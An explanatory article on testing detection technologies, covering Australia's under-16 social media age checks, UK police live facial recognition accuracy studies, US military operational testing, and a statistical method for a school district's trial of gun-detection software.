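| The platform checks all, and anyone who looks under 19 must pass a second, perfect check | 150 | 60 |

Checking every user with the existing software removes more accounts than checking half of them with perfect software, and the difference is largest for younger children. The first fix would therefore have been to check everyone. Once the platforms do that, the software's errors on users near 16 become the main obstacle, and a second check becomes worth adding.

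### Enforcement so far

In March 2026 eSafety said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and that it hoped to decide on some enforcement action by mid-year. To win a case, it must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, not just that some children still have accounts.

In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). On October 20 the communications minister, Anika Wells, said eSafety was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services, but it had not yet filed one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

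The platforms say they are complying. Meta reported in August that it had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts, and argued that phone operating systems or app stores should supply a single age signal to every platform. Apple already offers a tool that gives apps a user's age range. eSafety found that some platforms had not adopted such tools, including some that had called on app stores for years to do more.

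The High Court may strike down the law. In November it heard two challenges, one from a rights group and one from Reddit, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). The challenges mainly concern freedom of political communication and privacy, so a ruling is unlikely to settle how well the age checks work.

### What the trial could have predicted

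Anyone who had read about the trial's grey zone could have foreseen that face checks would wrongly pass many 14- and 15-year-olds. eSafety argues that the platforms which invited children of those ages to try a face check must have known this. The trial's suggestion of a second check near the age limit still looks sound, because the platforms' worst results came partly from omitting it.

The testers could also have predicted that people would use someone else's face or try repeatedly, but only by testing for it. They could have asked some of the students to try to get past each system at home by any means they liked, with as many tries as a platform might allow. The results would have given the government a range of pass rates to plan with, instead of a finding that the technology could work.

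Testing the vendors' software could not have predicted how many platforms would fail to use it, because that depended on choices the platforms had not yet made and on how strictly they expected the regulator to enforce the rule. KJR tested those choices with only 50 accounts, but did so after the rule had begun. The government could have required a trial of the platforms' finished sign-up pages a month before the rule began, when there was still time to correct them.

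The early results may also understate the system's eventual effect. Amanda Third, an academic who advised the trial and is helping to evaluate the rule, told Reuters that everyone expected platforms to start with users who had said they were children and turn to age inference by the middle of 2026. eSafety scheduled its next survey of children for June and July, which may be too early to see the full effect of that change.

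## Testing face recognition on live streets

The Australian trial tested products before anyone knew how the platforms would use them. British police have had live face recognition tested on streets where they use it, and the tests counted misses as well as false alarms. The software compares the faces in a video feed with a watchlist, a set of pictures of people the police want to find.

In July and August 2022, Britain's National Physical Laboratory sent recruited people past police cameras during five deployments in London and Cardiff. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) used the recordings from these deployments to evaluate software from the Japanese company NEC. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) describes how the laboratory reused the recordings to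 evaluate a different supplier's product.

### How the laboratory counted misses

The laboratory recruited most of its 401 participants from agencies for actors and extras, and the police supplied cadets under 18. Staff photographed each participant in the style of a police custody picture and gave them a badge with a barcode. Participants then walked past the cameras, usually ten times each, and staff scanned the badge after every walk. Staff logged 3,988 walks over 34.5 hours, during which an estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked past.

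The police were looking for real suspects at the time, so they left the participants off their own watchlist. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it through the software twice:

1. In the first run, the watchlist contained the participants' photographs and about 180,000 custody pictures of other people. If the software failed to recognise a participant on a logged walk, that was a miss.
2. In the second run, the watchlist contained only the other people's pictures. If the software matched a participant to one of them, that was a false alert.

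Each walk therefore tested the detection rate once and the false alarm rate once. The barcodes let the laboratory count a face as a miss even if the software never noticed it. The laboratory discarded all matches involving the public because nobody knew who those people were, but the crowd still blocked the cameras' view and gave the software a realistic workload.

The design combined a seeded trial on the street with a technology evaluation on stored video. The laboratory could compare two suppliers on identical footage, but it could not learn how officers would respond to the alerts.

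### Results for Corsight

Police forces have used Corsight's software at a threshold of 55 in some deployments. At that setting it recognised participants on 89% of their walks:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alerts in about 4,000 walks | Participants who caused them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 |

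The published rates for each group imply that one participant, a Black woman, caused five of the seven false alerts at threshold 55 in her ten walks. Without her, the measured false alarm rate would have been less than a third as high. Mansfield notes that a few people are often much more prone to false matches than everyone else, so 401 people walking ten times each provide much less evidence about the false alarm rate than 4,000 different people would.

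The detection rate also varied between deployments. NEC's software had the same overall rate of 89%, but it did well and badly on different days:

| Deployment in 2022 | Corsight, threshold 55 | NEC, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, July 7 | 84% | 90% |
| Oxford Street, July 14 | 91% | 91% |
| Oxford Street, July 16 | 85% | 83% |
| Piccadilly Circus, July 28 | 93% | 89% |
| Cardiff, August 13 | 91% | 94% |

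Different participants came on different days, which explains some of the variation down each column. It doesn't explain the differences across a row, because both products processed the same video. On July 7, for example, Corsight missed 16% of walks and NEC missed 10%. A buyer therefore can't assume that a site that suits one product will suit another.

### How a result for 180,000 pictures becomes one for 18,000

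The laboratory's best-known figure for Corsight is a false alarm rate of 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 pictures. The laboratory calculated this rate from the test with 180,000 pictures rather than observing it.

The software compares each passer-by with every picture on the watchlist. If the chance of a false match with any one picture is p, and the watchlist has N pictures, then the chance of at least one false match is:

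1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ N × p, when N × p is small

So a watchlist with a tenth of the pictures should produce about a tenth of the false alerts. Seven false alerts in 3,988 walks is about 1 in 570, so the rate should be about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 pictures and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. The detection rate hardly changes, because the right picture is still on the list and only has to score above the threshold.

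The very large watchlist was a sensible choice, because with 18,000 pictures the laboratory would have expected only 0.7 false alerts in the whole test. It would quite probably have seen none, and learned only that the rate was low.

But scaling adds no evidence, so the 1 in 5,700 still rests on three people, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The formula also gives an average over many possible watchlists. If the woman with five false alerts resembled one particular picture, a force with that picture on its watchlist would stop her again and again, while other forces would never notice her.

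A real police watchlist is also unlikely to have equal numbers of men and women, or equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, as the laboratory's did.

The scaled figures are easy to misread when comparing products. Mansfield gives NEC's false alarm rate as 1 in 6,000, which looks slightly better than Corsight's 1 in 5,700, but NEC's figure is for a watchlist of 10,000 pictures. With 18,000 pictures, it would be about 1 in 3,300. Even after this adjustment, NEC's 12 false alerts from seven people and Corsight's seven from three people are too few to show which product is better.

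### Differences between groups

At threshold 55, Corsight's detection rate ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men. The laboratory concluded that this difference could be due to chance. It also found too few false alerts at that threshold to establish any difference in the false alarm rate.

Racial differences were clearer at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 45, the software raised false alerts on 3.5% of Black participants' walks and 0.1% of white participants' walks. The rate was highest for Black women, at 5%.

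The laboratory's judgement of whether this was fair depended on the size of the watchlist. Police guidance suggests that the false alarm rate should usually be below 1 in 1,000. At threshold 50, the scaled rate for Black women was about 1 in 3,750 with 1,800 pictures, which meets that guideline, but about 1 in 375 with 18,000. By the laboratory's criteria, a force could therefore make a fair system unfair by loading more pictures.

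### What made the test easier than ordinary use

The participants' photographs were nearly ideal. Staff took them on the same day as the walks, with even lighting and a plain background, and retook any that did not meet the police standard. A real custody picture may be just as clear, but the person in it may have aged, lost weight or grown a beard since it was taken. Mansfield acknowledges that software will probably recognise people less often from old photographs, and that the study could not measure this.

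All five days were bright and sunny, so the results don't show how well the system works in rain or on a winter evening. Several participants chose to wear hats and sunglasses, as many shoppers did.

The laboratory told participants to walk normally and said they need not look at the camera. But it also told them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and not to bunch into one large group. According to a footnote, in reality "some of the crowd intentionally or accidentally avoid showing their face", but the study focused on faces the system processed.

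That exclusion matters a lot when the targets are wanted by the police. Suppose one in five of them looks down or turns away, and the software recognises only 20% of those. The overall detection rate would drop from 89% to about 75%, even if everything else matched the test.

Some conditions were harder than usual. Compression had visibly damaged parts of the recorded video, and nobody adjusted the software as the light changed. The streets were also busy. NEC's detection rate was 91% when up to 70 people a minute walked towards the cameras and 85% when there were more. On the most crowded day, NEC's software recognised 91% of participants taller than 170 centimetres but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the view. A buyer who tests only on a quiet morning would miss this problem.

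#### Settings chosen after the event

In Cardiff the temperature reached 33°C and the police cameras failed. Officers brought in a replacement but skipped the usual setup, and NEC's detection rate fell sharply because faces in the new picture were smaller and less often turned towards the camera. The laboratory later changed the software's face detection settings, ran the video again and recovered the lost accuracy.

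It also relaxed the settings for the London video, which raised NEC's overall detection rate from 85% to 89% and the number of false alerts from 10 to 12. This was a reasonable way to find out what the software could do, but a police force can't rerun a live deployment on Oxford Street with different settings. It would reach 89% only if it had chosen equally good settings beforehand.

### From photographs to the street

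Police and vendors often cite much higher figures from NIST, which tests face recognition algorithms on large collections of photographs. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) reports that the best algorithms reach 99.95% accuracy in such tests, some of which involve up to 12 million faces. Most of the pictures are mugshots and similar images. About 14% come from webcams at service desks, where conditions are less controlled but still much easier than on a crowded pavement.

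Mansfield's study also tested NEC's algorithm on still photographs of the same participants. In about 4,000 searches, the correct person was always the top match. Only 13 of the correct matches scored below 0.653, so with a threshold of 0.6 the algorithm would have missed at most 0.3% of them. On the street video it missed 11%. The people and the matching algorithm were the same, so nearly all of the extra misses must have come from how the cameras captured the faces and how the software picked them out of the crowd.

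Canmetin and colleagues also object that benchmark collections are too small, because some systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. The objection is fair for those systems, but it matters little for a police van with a watchlist of 10,000, where picture quality is the larger problem.

#### The same software in Essex

Essex Police bought Corsight's software after the supplier provided results from NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security, according to the force's equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026). The force later commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test the software in use. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during live deployments.

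The software recognised only about half of the people on the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the threshold as 55. At the same setting, the National Physical Laboratory measured a recognition rate of 89%. The miss rate was therefore more than four times as high as in the laboratory's test, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

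The cause could be the cameras, the light, the reference photographs, the software version or how the actors behaved, and the two headline results aren't enough to tell which of these were responsible. But a police force that had relied on the 89% figure would have expected to miss about one wanted person in nine, when it may have been missing nearly one in two.

### What police figures can show

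The Metropolitan Police publish some of the most detailed figures from ordinary use. According to their *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), London's cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and deployments led to 962 arrests. The system raised false alerts for ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

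That is a false alarm rate of about 1 in 300,000. At Mansfield's estimated rate of 1 in 6,000, there would have been about 500 false alerts, so the system produced far fewer in the field than the test predicted. The main reason is probably the higher threshold. The Met uses 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, whereas the estimate is for 0.6. The laboratory test produced no false alerts at 0.64.

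NEC's software missed more people at the threshold that produced the low false alarm rate. At 0.64, it recognised participants on 79% of walks, compared with 85% at 0.6 with the same face detection settings. If the Met quotes its own false alarm rate beside the laboratory's 89% detection rate, it is combining results from two different thresholds.

Still, the alerts are very precise for such rare targets. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99% of alerts were correct, even though only about one scanned face in 3,000 led to an arrest. With targets this rare, a gun detection product with a false alarm rate of 1% would be far less precise. More recent figures are similar, with 12 false alerts in 2025 from more than three million faces, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

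#### Why nobody can count the misses

Officers can check an alert by looking at the two pictures or asking the person for identification but, as with weapons scanners, a miss leaves no record. The Met would have reported the same 962 arrests whether the software had recognised 79% of the wanted people who passed and missed about 260, or recognised half and missed another 962.

A buyer can learn little from field figures alone, as a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations shows. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* that there had been no correct alerts after 330,000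 faces.

The false alarm rate, about 1 in 500,000, was slightly lower than the Met's, but precision over those first 330,000 faces was zero. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist came through the stations, or perhaps some did, but they kept their heads down or the software missed them. A few dozen seeded walks would have helped the police tell these explanations apart.

Crime figures don't measure how well the cameras work either. During a six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, police made more than 170 arrests and crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The cameras may have contributed to the fall, but crime changes from year to year for many reasons.

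#### An older dispute about the error rate

The Met reported an error rate of 0.1% for its earlier trials, from 2016 to 2019, but an independent review, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), led to headlines of 81%. Verdict explains that the Met's figure was a share of all the faces scanned, while the 81% was a share of the alerts. The 4% and 90% from the New York subway differ in the same way.

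The reviewers could confirm only eight of the 42 matches as correct. Some of the other 34 (81%) may have been unconfirmed rather than wrong. Precision appears to have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't describe the current system.

### Who the false alerts fall on

Critics object most strongly to police claims that the system is free of bias. Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the 2019 review, told The Guardian that the Met's claim rested on "just seven false matches" in Mansfield's study. Seven is actually the number of participants who had a false alert at threshold 0.6. Three were Black, four were Asian and none was white. Fussey's point still holds, because a test with so few such people could easily miss a real difference between groups.

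The study found no false matches at 0.64, the Met's own setting, although Fussey also complained that it had not assessed them there. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare at 0.64, but without any false alerts, we can't tell whom they would affect.

Others have questioned how well the participants represent the people police scan. Canmetin and colleagues note that the laboratory had relatively few participants aged 12 to 18 and none under 12, although there are concerns about police stopping schoolchildren after alerts. Most of the young participants also came on the most crowded day, so Mansfield could not fully separate the effect of age from the effect of crowding.

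The police can reasonably answer some of this criticism. They commissioned an outside laboratory, published its results, including the unfavourable ones at low thresholds, and chose a stricter setting than the laboratory recommended. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge welcomed the 2023 tests as an answer to calls for independent scrutiny, but said more work was needed on fairness and accountability.

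The Met's reply about its field results is weaker. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing". The Met replied that the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant.

Even a sample of ten people can be lopsided enough to be meaningful. If false alerts were random and 40% of the people who walked past the cameras had been Black, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black would be only about 1%. The Met may have used a different test. The algorithm also may not be the cause, because a watchlist with many pictures of Black people gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match.

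In absolute terms, ten false alerts in a year, with six short conversations, are a small harm compared with 962 arrests, if nothing worse happens. But some encounters may be less mild. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner whom the system wrongly identified in February 2024, described the stop as "intimidating" and "aggressive". Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the technology in court and lost. The Met says the judgment confirms that it is acting lawfully, but that doesn't show how accurate the system is.

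#### A difference in detection

The Cambridge study also found that Corsight's software was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants on the watchlist than participants from other ethnic groups. Matt Bland, a criminologist who co-wrote the study, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. Essex Police (2026) acknowledge that the National Physical Laboratory found the same tendency for Black men, although that result could have been due to chance.

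The Cambridge researchers also found that four of the six people the software misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. They thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this.

Essex Police paused their deployments, worked with the supplier, revised their procedures and resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update reports that Corsight has since announced 353,000 scans without a false match. That is encouraging on false alerts, but it can't show whether the software still misses half of the wanted people, or whether it now recognises them equally often across different groups.

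## How a buyer can run a realistic trial

Essex Police could send more volunteers past the cameras to find out how many wanted people Corsight's software now misses. A school considering gun detection software can run a similar test with replica guns. It can also measure false alarms, camera coverage and the staff's response before it commits to years of fees. Much of the method comes from the armed forces, because US law has required realistic trials of major weapons for decades.

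### Military operational testing

In 1983 the US Congress created a Pentagon office to oversee realistic tests of new weapons, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed tests. The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The office's director reports directly to the defense secretary and to Congress, which makes it harder for a military service to hide poor test results for a weapon it wants.

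The U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Ordinary soldiers therefore have to operate the weapon, rather than engineers who know its quirks, and they have to face an opponent who is trying to win.

For major weapons, the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, except for those who would help operate or maintain the weapon in combat. A similar exception makes sense for gun detection, because the vendor's analysts often review the alerts. They should do their normal job during a trial, but they shouldn't plan it or score the results.

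The test office must also report before a major weapon goes into full production. The report covers whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective in combat, according to DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), a handbook from the Pentagon's school for its buyers.

#### The Sergeant York gun

GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability*, a 1983 report by Congress's audit office, describes the testing of a radar-guided gun, mounted on a tank, for defending troops against helicopters and planes. The Army wanted the gun quickly. It dropped its planned reliability tests after the contractor delivered an unacceptable prototype, and did not plan to have its independent testers check reliability until after initial production. Meanwhile, the contractor and the Army's project manager jointly directed some of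 the reliability tests.

Two years later, GAO found that several other weapons, including the B-1B bomber, had also entered production with too little operational testing. It added that reports to Congress had omitted or misrepresented some test results.

Congress agreed to release more money for the Sergeant York only if Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger certified that the gun met its specifications. The new test office monitored the trials, and Time reported that its director, Jack Krings, concluded the gun was "not operationally effective" at protecting friendly forces in simulated combat. Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* reported that the gun had trouble hitting even a hovering helicopter in field tests, and that the project took ten years and cost $1.8 billion.

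Weinberger cancelled the gun in August 1985 and said this would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). A realistic trial of the prototype might have saved much of the $1.8 billion as well.

Weinberger's reason was that the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over the weapons the Army already had. A school should likewise compare the software with the safeguards it already has. Software that finds most visible guns may add little at a front door where staff would see them anyway.

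#### The test office in 2026

The law still requires operational testing, but far fewer people now oversee it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the test office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also gives 30 posts after the cuts, rising to 45 by January 2026, but its breakdown of posts before the cuts adds up to only 89. The number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

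Some new weapons may not go through this kind of testing. In February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of about 110 programs on a faster route to the field, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The letter cites a concern in the GAO audit that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests.

The office has also removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, more than $300 million a year according to Hegseth's memorandum. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes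 risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

The rules are still a good model for a school, as long as somebody has the time to apply them and publishes the results.

### Deciding what would count as a pass

Suppose a school district with 400 cameras is considering software that detects visible guns. It decides to try the software on 20 cameras at one high school.

The district first writes down where and when the software will have to work, such as the main entrance in the morning, the cafeteria at lunch and the car park at dusk. A Pennsylvania superintendent told Reese that about 1,000 students may come through one or two high school entrances in 20 to 25 minutes. That is 40 to 50 a minute, so a trial in which people walk past one at a time would be much too easy.

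The district should check its camera coverage before it installs any software, because the results may change which cameras it decides to monitor. Someone picks 100 random spots on the school's floor plan and, while the building is empty, stands at each one with a replica gun. A colleague checks whether any of the 20 cameras shows the gun at the size the vendor requires. If only 38 spots pass, no software can find a gun at the other 62. The check takes about a day and might have exposed the gap in the cafeteria at Antioch.

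Next, the district writes down what results would be good enough. If it waits until the results are in, it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets, especially after months of work with a friendly vendor.

A pass mark for false alarms should be a number of alerts, because a small percentage can still mean a lot of work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that when the Upper Darby school district near Philadelphia was considering Evolv's walk-through scanners, an official estimated that about 10% of the high school's 4,400 students would need a search. At one minute each, those 440 searches would take more than seven hours of staff time every morning. Administrators had earlier proposed a pilot, partly to find out how many students would need extra screening and how many staff it would take.

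The example district chooses these pass marks:

| What the trial measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Misses | At most 6 in 120 walks with a replica gun in view of a monitored camera |
| False alarms that reach school staff | At most 10 in four weeks on 20 cameras |
| Speed | A confirmed alert reaches school safety staff within 30 seconds in at least nine cases out of ten |
| Cancellations | Everyone who received an alert also learns that it was cancelled |

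A gun counts as missed if no confirmed alert reaches the school, whether the software or a human reviewer was at fault.

### How many walks are enough

A vendor may offer a much shorter test, with perhaps 20 walks. If the software detects the gun every time, it could still have a fairly high miss rate. Suppose it misses a share m of guns, and the result of each walk is independent of the others. The chance that it detects all the guns in n walks is:

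(1 − m)ⁿ

Software with a miss rate of 5% would detect all 20 guns about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while software with a miss rate of 13.9% would do so only 5% of the time. After 20 walks without a miss, statisticians therefore say "at 95% confidence" that the miss rate is no more than 13.9%. It could be higher, but then the chance of detecting all 20 guns would have been less than one in 20.

To find this limit for any number of clean walks, set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve for m:

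m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To find the number of clean walks needed to show that the miss rate is below m, solve for n instead:

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − m)

For a miss rate of 5%, this gives 58.4, so the district would need 59 walks without a miss. For 1%, it would need 299. Dividing 3 by the number of walks approximates the limit, giving 15% for 20 walks.

The district needs more walks if it allows some misses:

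| Misses allowed | Walks to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 6 | 116 | 234 | 1,182 |

The extra walks are often worth the trouble, because good products can easily fail a test that allows no misses. Software with a 1% miss rate would fail the 59-walk test about 45% of the time. In the example district's test, which allows six misses in 120 walks, software would pass 93% of the time with a 3% miss rate, about 61% with a 5% miss rate, and 4% with a 10% miss rate.

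#### Ranges for tests with misses

When a test does find misses, the district can calculate a range for the true miss rate. Evolv's scanner missed 10 large knives in 24 walk-throughs in the NCS4 test, which gives a 95% range of about 22% to 63%. If the true miss rate were 22%, the chance of ten or more misses would be only 2.5%, and if it were 63%, the chance of ten or fewer would also be 2.5%.

The scanner's true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from about one large knife in five to nearly two in three. With 40 misses in 96 walks, the same proportion, the range would be 32% to 52%. Halving the width of the range generally takes about four times as many walks.

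These ranges account only for chance, not for gaps in the conditions tested. If all 120 walks took place at noon, the district would learn almost nothing about how the product performs at dusk.

#### Why new people are worth more than repeated walks

The formulas also assume that the walks are independent, which they won't be if the same few people do all the walking. Suppose the software tends to miss a dark gun against a dark sleeve. A volunteer in a pale shirt could walk past 100 times without revealing the problem, while one in a black coat might produce ten misses in ten walks and make the miss rate look far worse than it is.

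Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent walks the test is really worth:

effective number of walks = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of walks and k is the number per person. The correlation ρ measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than different people's results and 1 if they are always the same. With an invented correlation of 0.3, a test with 120 walks could be worth anything from 32 to 120 independent ones:

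| Volunteers | Walks each | Effective number of walks | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 32 | 9% |
| 40 | 3 | 75 | 4% |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 2.5% |

Nobody knows the correlation before the trial, but the district can estimate it afterwards from how the misses cluster. It should also vary the guns, clothing and camera positions, because using one replica for every walk causes the same problem. In the example, the district recruits 40 volunteers, who each do three walks with a different gun and camera each time. If each volunteer's results still had a correlation of 0.3, six misses in 120 walks would rule out miss rates above about 11%, but would not rule out a rate of 10%.

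### Running the trial

Before the trial starts, the vendor can spend a few days setting up the software on the school's cameras. The district then writes down the software version, the threshold, the list of cameras and the process for reviewing alerts, and none of these may change until the trial ends. Otherwise the vendor could use a cautious threshold while the district counts false alarms and a sensitive one while it counts misses. The district will need a contract that gives it the right to test this way.

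Vendors may fairly point out that they update their software every few weeks, so the frozen version will soon be out of date. The district can therefore save the video of its volunteers and run each new version on it. Replaying the video costs little and will show whether an update has made the software worse at finding the same guns. It can't replace the live trial, because the vendor could eventually tune the software to those clips.

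The district should also use its existing cameras, including the ones with dirty lenses. If the vendor wants to replace a camera, the district should add the price of the replacement to the cost of the product.

#### Counting false alarms

The software first runs in shadow mode for four weeks of ordinary school days. The vendor's analysts review its alerts as usual, but they send confirmed alerts to one trained person at the district instead of to principals or the police. That person records whether each alert was correct. In a slight departure from pure shadow mode, they would still call the police if they saw a real gunman, because no school could defend ignoring one.

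Suppose the software raises 60 false alarms in 20 school days, and the analysts dismiss 54 of them. The other six reach the district, which is within the limit of ten, so the product passes.

The test ran 20 cameras for 20 days, which produced as much video as the district's 400 cameras would in one day. After a full rollout, staff could therefore expect about six false alarms a day, and the analysts about 60. Because the staff estimate is based on so few alerts, its 95% range is roughly two to 13 a day. If that range is too wide for planning, the district can run the software for longer or on more cameras.

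Even if this one school had no false alarms in 20 days, the true rate could still be about 0.15 a day, or 27 in a school year of 180 days, by the same reasoning as for misses. The four weeks should also include conditions and events likely to cause errors, such as dark afternoons, a football game or a school play with prop guns.

#### Counting misses with replica guns

When the National Physical Laboratory tested face recognition in London, it could send volunteers through real crowds because their faces would not alarm anyone. A replica gun could cause a panic or lead a police officer to shoot the person holding it. The district therefore runs its tests with replica guns on two weekends when no students are in the building.

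The district tells the police, the emergency dispatchers, the neighbours and all its staff well in advance. A police officer stays on site, and a marshal counts the replicas out and back in. Matthews reports that Omnilert's system can notify designated police personnel directly, so a district using such a system would have to switch off those notifications for the day. If the safety officer calls a halt, everyone stops and puts down whatever they are holding.

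Some of the 40 adult volunteers carry replica guns. The rest act as the crowd and carry phones, umbrellas, water bottles and power drills. Every replica has to be in view of a monitored camera at some point, because the earlier check has already measured coverage. A random draw decides who carries a replica and when, so that the vendor's analysts can't guess who has one from the order of the walks.

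The analysts know that a trial is taking place and will see far more guns than on a normal weekend, so they will probably miss a smaller share of them, as the volunteers in Wolfe's luggage experiment did. The district can reduce this effect by slipping some of the recorded walks into the analysts' queue over the following weeks, one or two at a time, provided that none of these alerts can reach the police.

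These are the invented results:

| Place and light | Walks | Misses | 95% range for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrances and corridors, daytime | 60 | 2 | 0.4% to 12% |
| Crowded cafeteria | 30 | 3 | 2% to 27% |
| Car park at dusk | 30 | 9 | 15% to 49% |
| **Total** | **120** | **14** | **7% to 19%** |

The product fails because it missed 14 cases and the district allowed only six misses. In 11 of the 14, the software raised no alert. In the other three, it raised an alert, but the vendor's analysts dismissed it.

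Most of the misses in the table were in the car park at dusk, so the district could install better lights there and test again. It should keep the same pass mark, use new walks in all three places and publish both results. If it simply repeated the test until the product passed, it would be choosing the best take, as a vendor can when filming a demonstration. A product with a 10% miss rate has a 4% chance of passing one test but an 11% chance of passing at least one of three.

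The same weekends are a good time to test the response. The school's own safety staff and principal receive the alerts on their usual phones, with the word "exercise" in each message, and the district records how long each alert takes to arrive. The district also cancels a few alerts and, some minutes later, asks every recipient whether the alert is still active. At Kenwood High School, the district would probably have learned by asking this that a principal could miss a cancellation.

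#### Letting people try to defeat it

The volunteers follow instructions, so they won't discover what a determined student might. The district gives a separate team of two people two more days, again with the school closed, and asks them to get a replica past the cameras by any safe means. The team should know about as much as a student would. They can see where the cameras are, and they learn after each attempt whether it raised an alert, but they don't see the vendor's technical documents.

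The team's results don't belong in the average with the other 120 walks, because the team is looking for the software's worst performance. When the team finds a method that seems to work, it should repeat the method to measure its reliability. If the method succeeds ten times out of ten, its true success rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence (by the zero-miss formula, 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74).

Testers will be able to defeat any camera product at this stage, since anyone can hide a gun in a bag. The district will still learn whether defeating the software takes an afternoon of experiments or one obvious trick, and whether a guard or a locked door would compensate for the weakness.

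#### Scoring and publishing

After the trial, the vendor will probably argue that some misses shouldn't count because the gun was hardly visible, and it may be right about a few. But if the district removed eight of the 14 misses for this reason and kept every successful detection, a clear fail would become a pass, with six misses in 112 walks.

To prevent this, two people who don't work for the vendor or the department buying the software watch the video of every walk. They decide whether the gun was visible without knowing whether the software detected it. The district removes a walk only if both say the gun couldn't be seen, even if the software detected it. It replaces each walk it removes to keep the total at 120.

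The district then publishes the numbers of walks, misses and false alarms in each condition, along with the software version and the threshold. The vendor may correct factual errors in the draft, and the district publishes a list of the corrections. The district can keep the separate team's methods and the exact camera positions private, because parents and other buyers don't need them to judge the product. Publishing the miss rate carries the risk that Evolv warns about, but keeping it secret could lead everyone else to trust the software too much.

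### The trial at Hempfield

Hempfield Area High School's trial of CurvePoint's Wi-AI, a weapons sensor that uses Wi-Fi rather than cameras, was much less complete but still well worth running. Like a buyer of a vision product, the school needed to know whether a promising product would work at its own doors.

Some earlier signs had been encouraging. In a demonstration at the nearby Chartiers Valley district, the system found a concealed handgun in a student's bag and alerted a school officer, according to WPXI's *Chartiers Valley Tests Wi-Fi-based weapon detection in school safety pilot*. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, told Reese the system had been 95% accurate in laboratory tests, with a false positive rate of 4%. Smith admitted that a real school might have weapons, or ways of hiding them, the system had not yet learned.

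Smith promised the same 95% to the first group of schools. According to StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, each school would agree on acceptance criteria with CurvePoint, and there would be "no risk to you" if the system fell short. Nobody had yet independently audited the technology. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union challenged CurvePoint to pay for an outside evaluation and publish all its data. Smith said the company would welcome a discussion about an independent review once the system was online.

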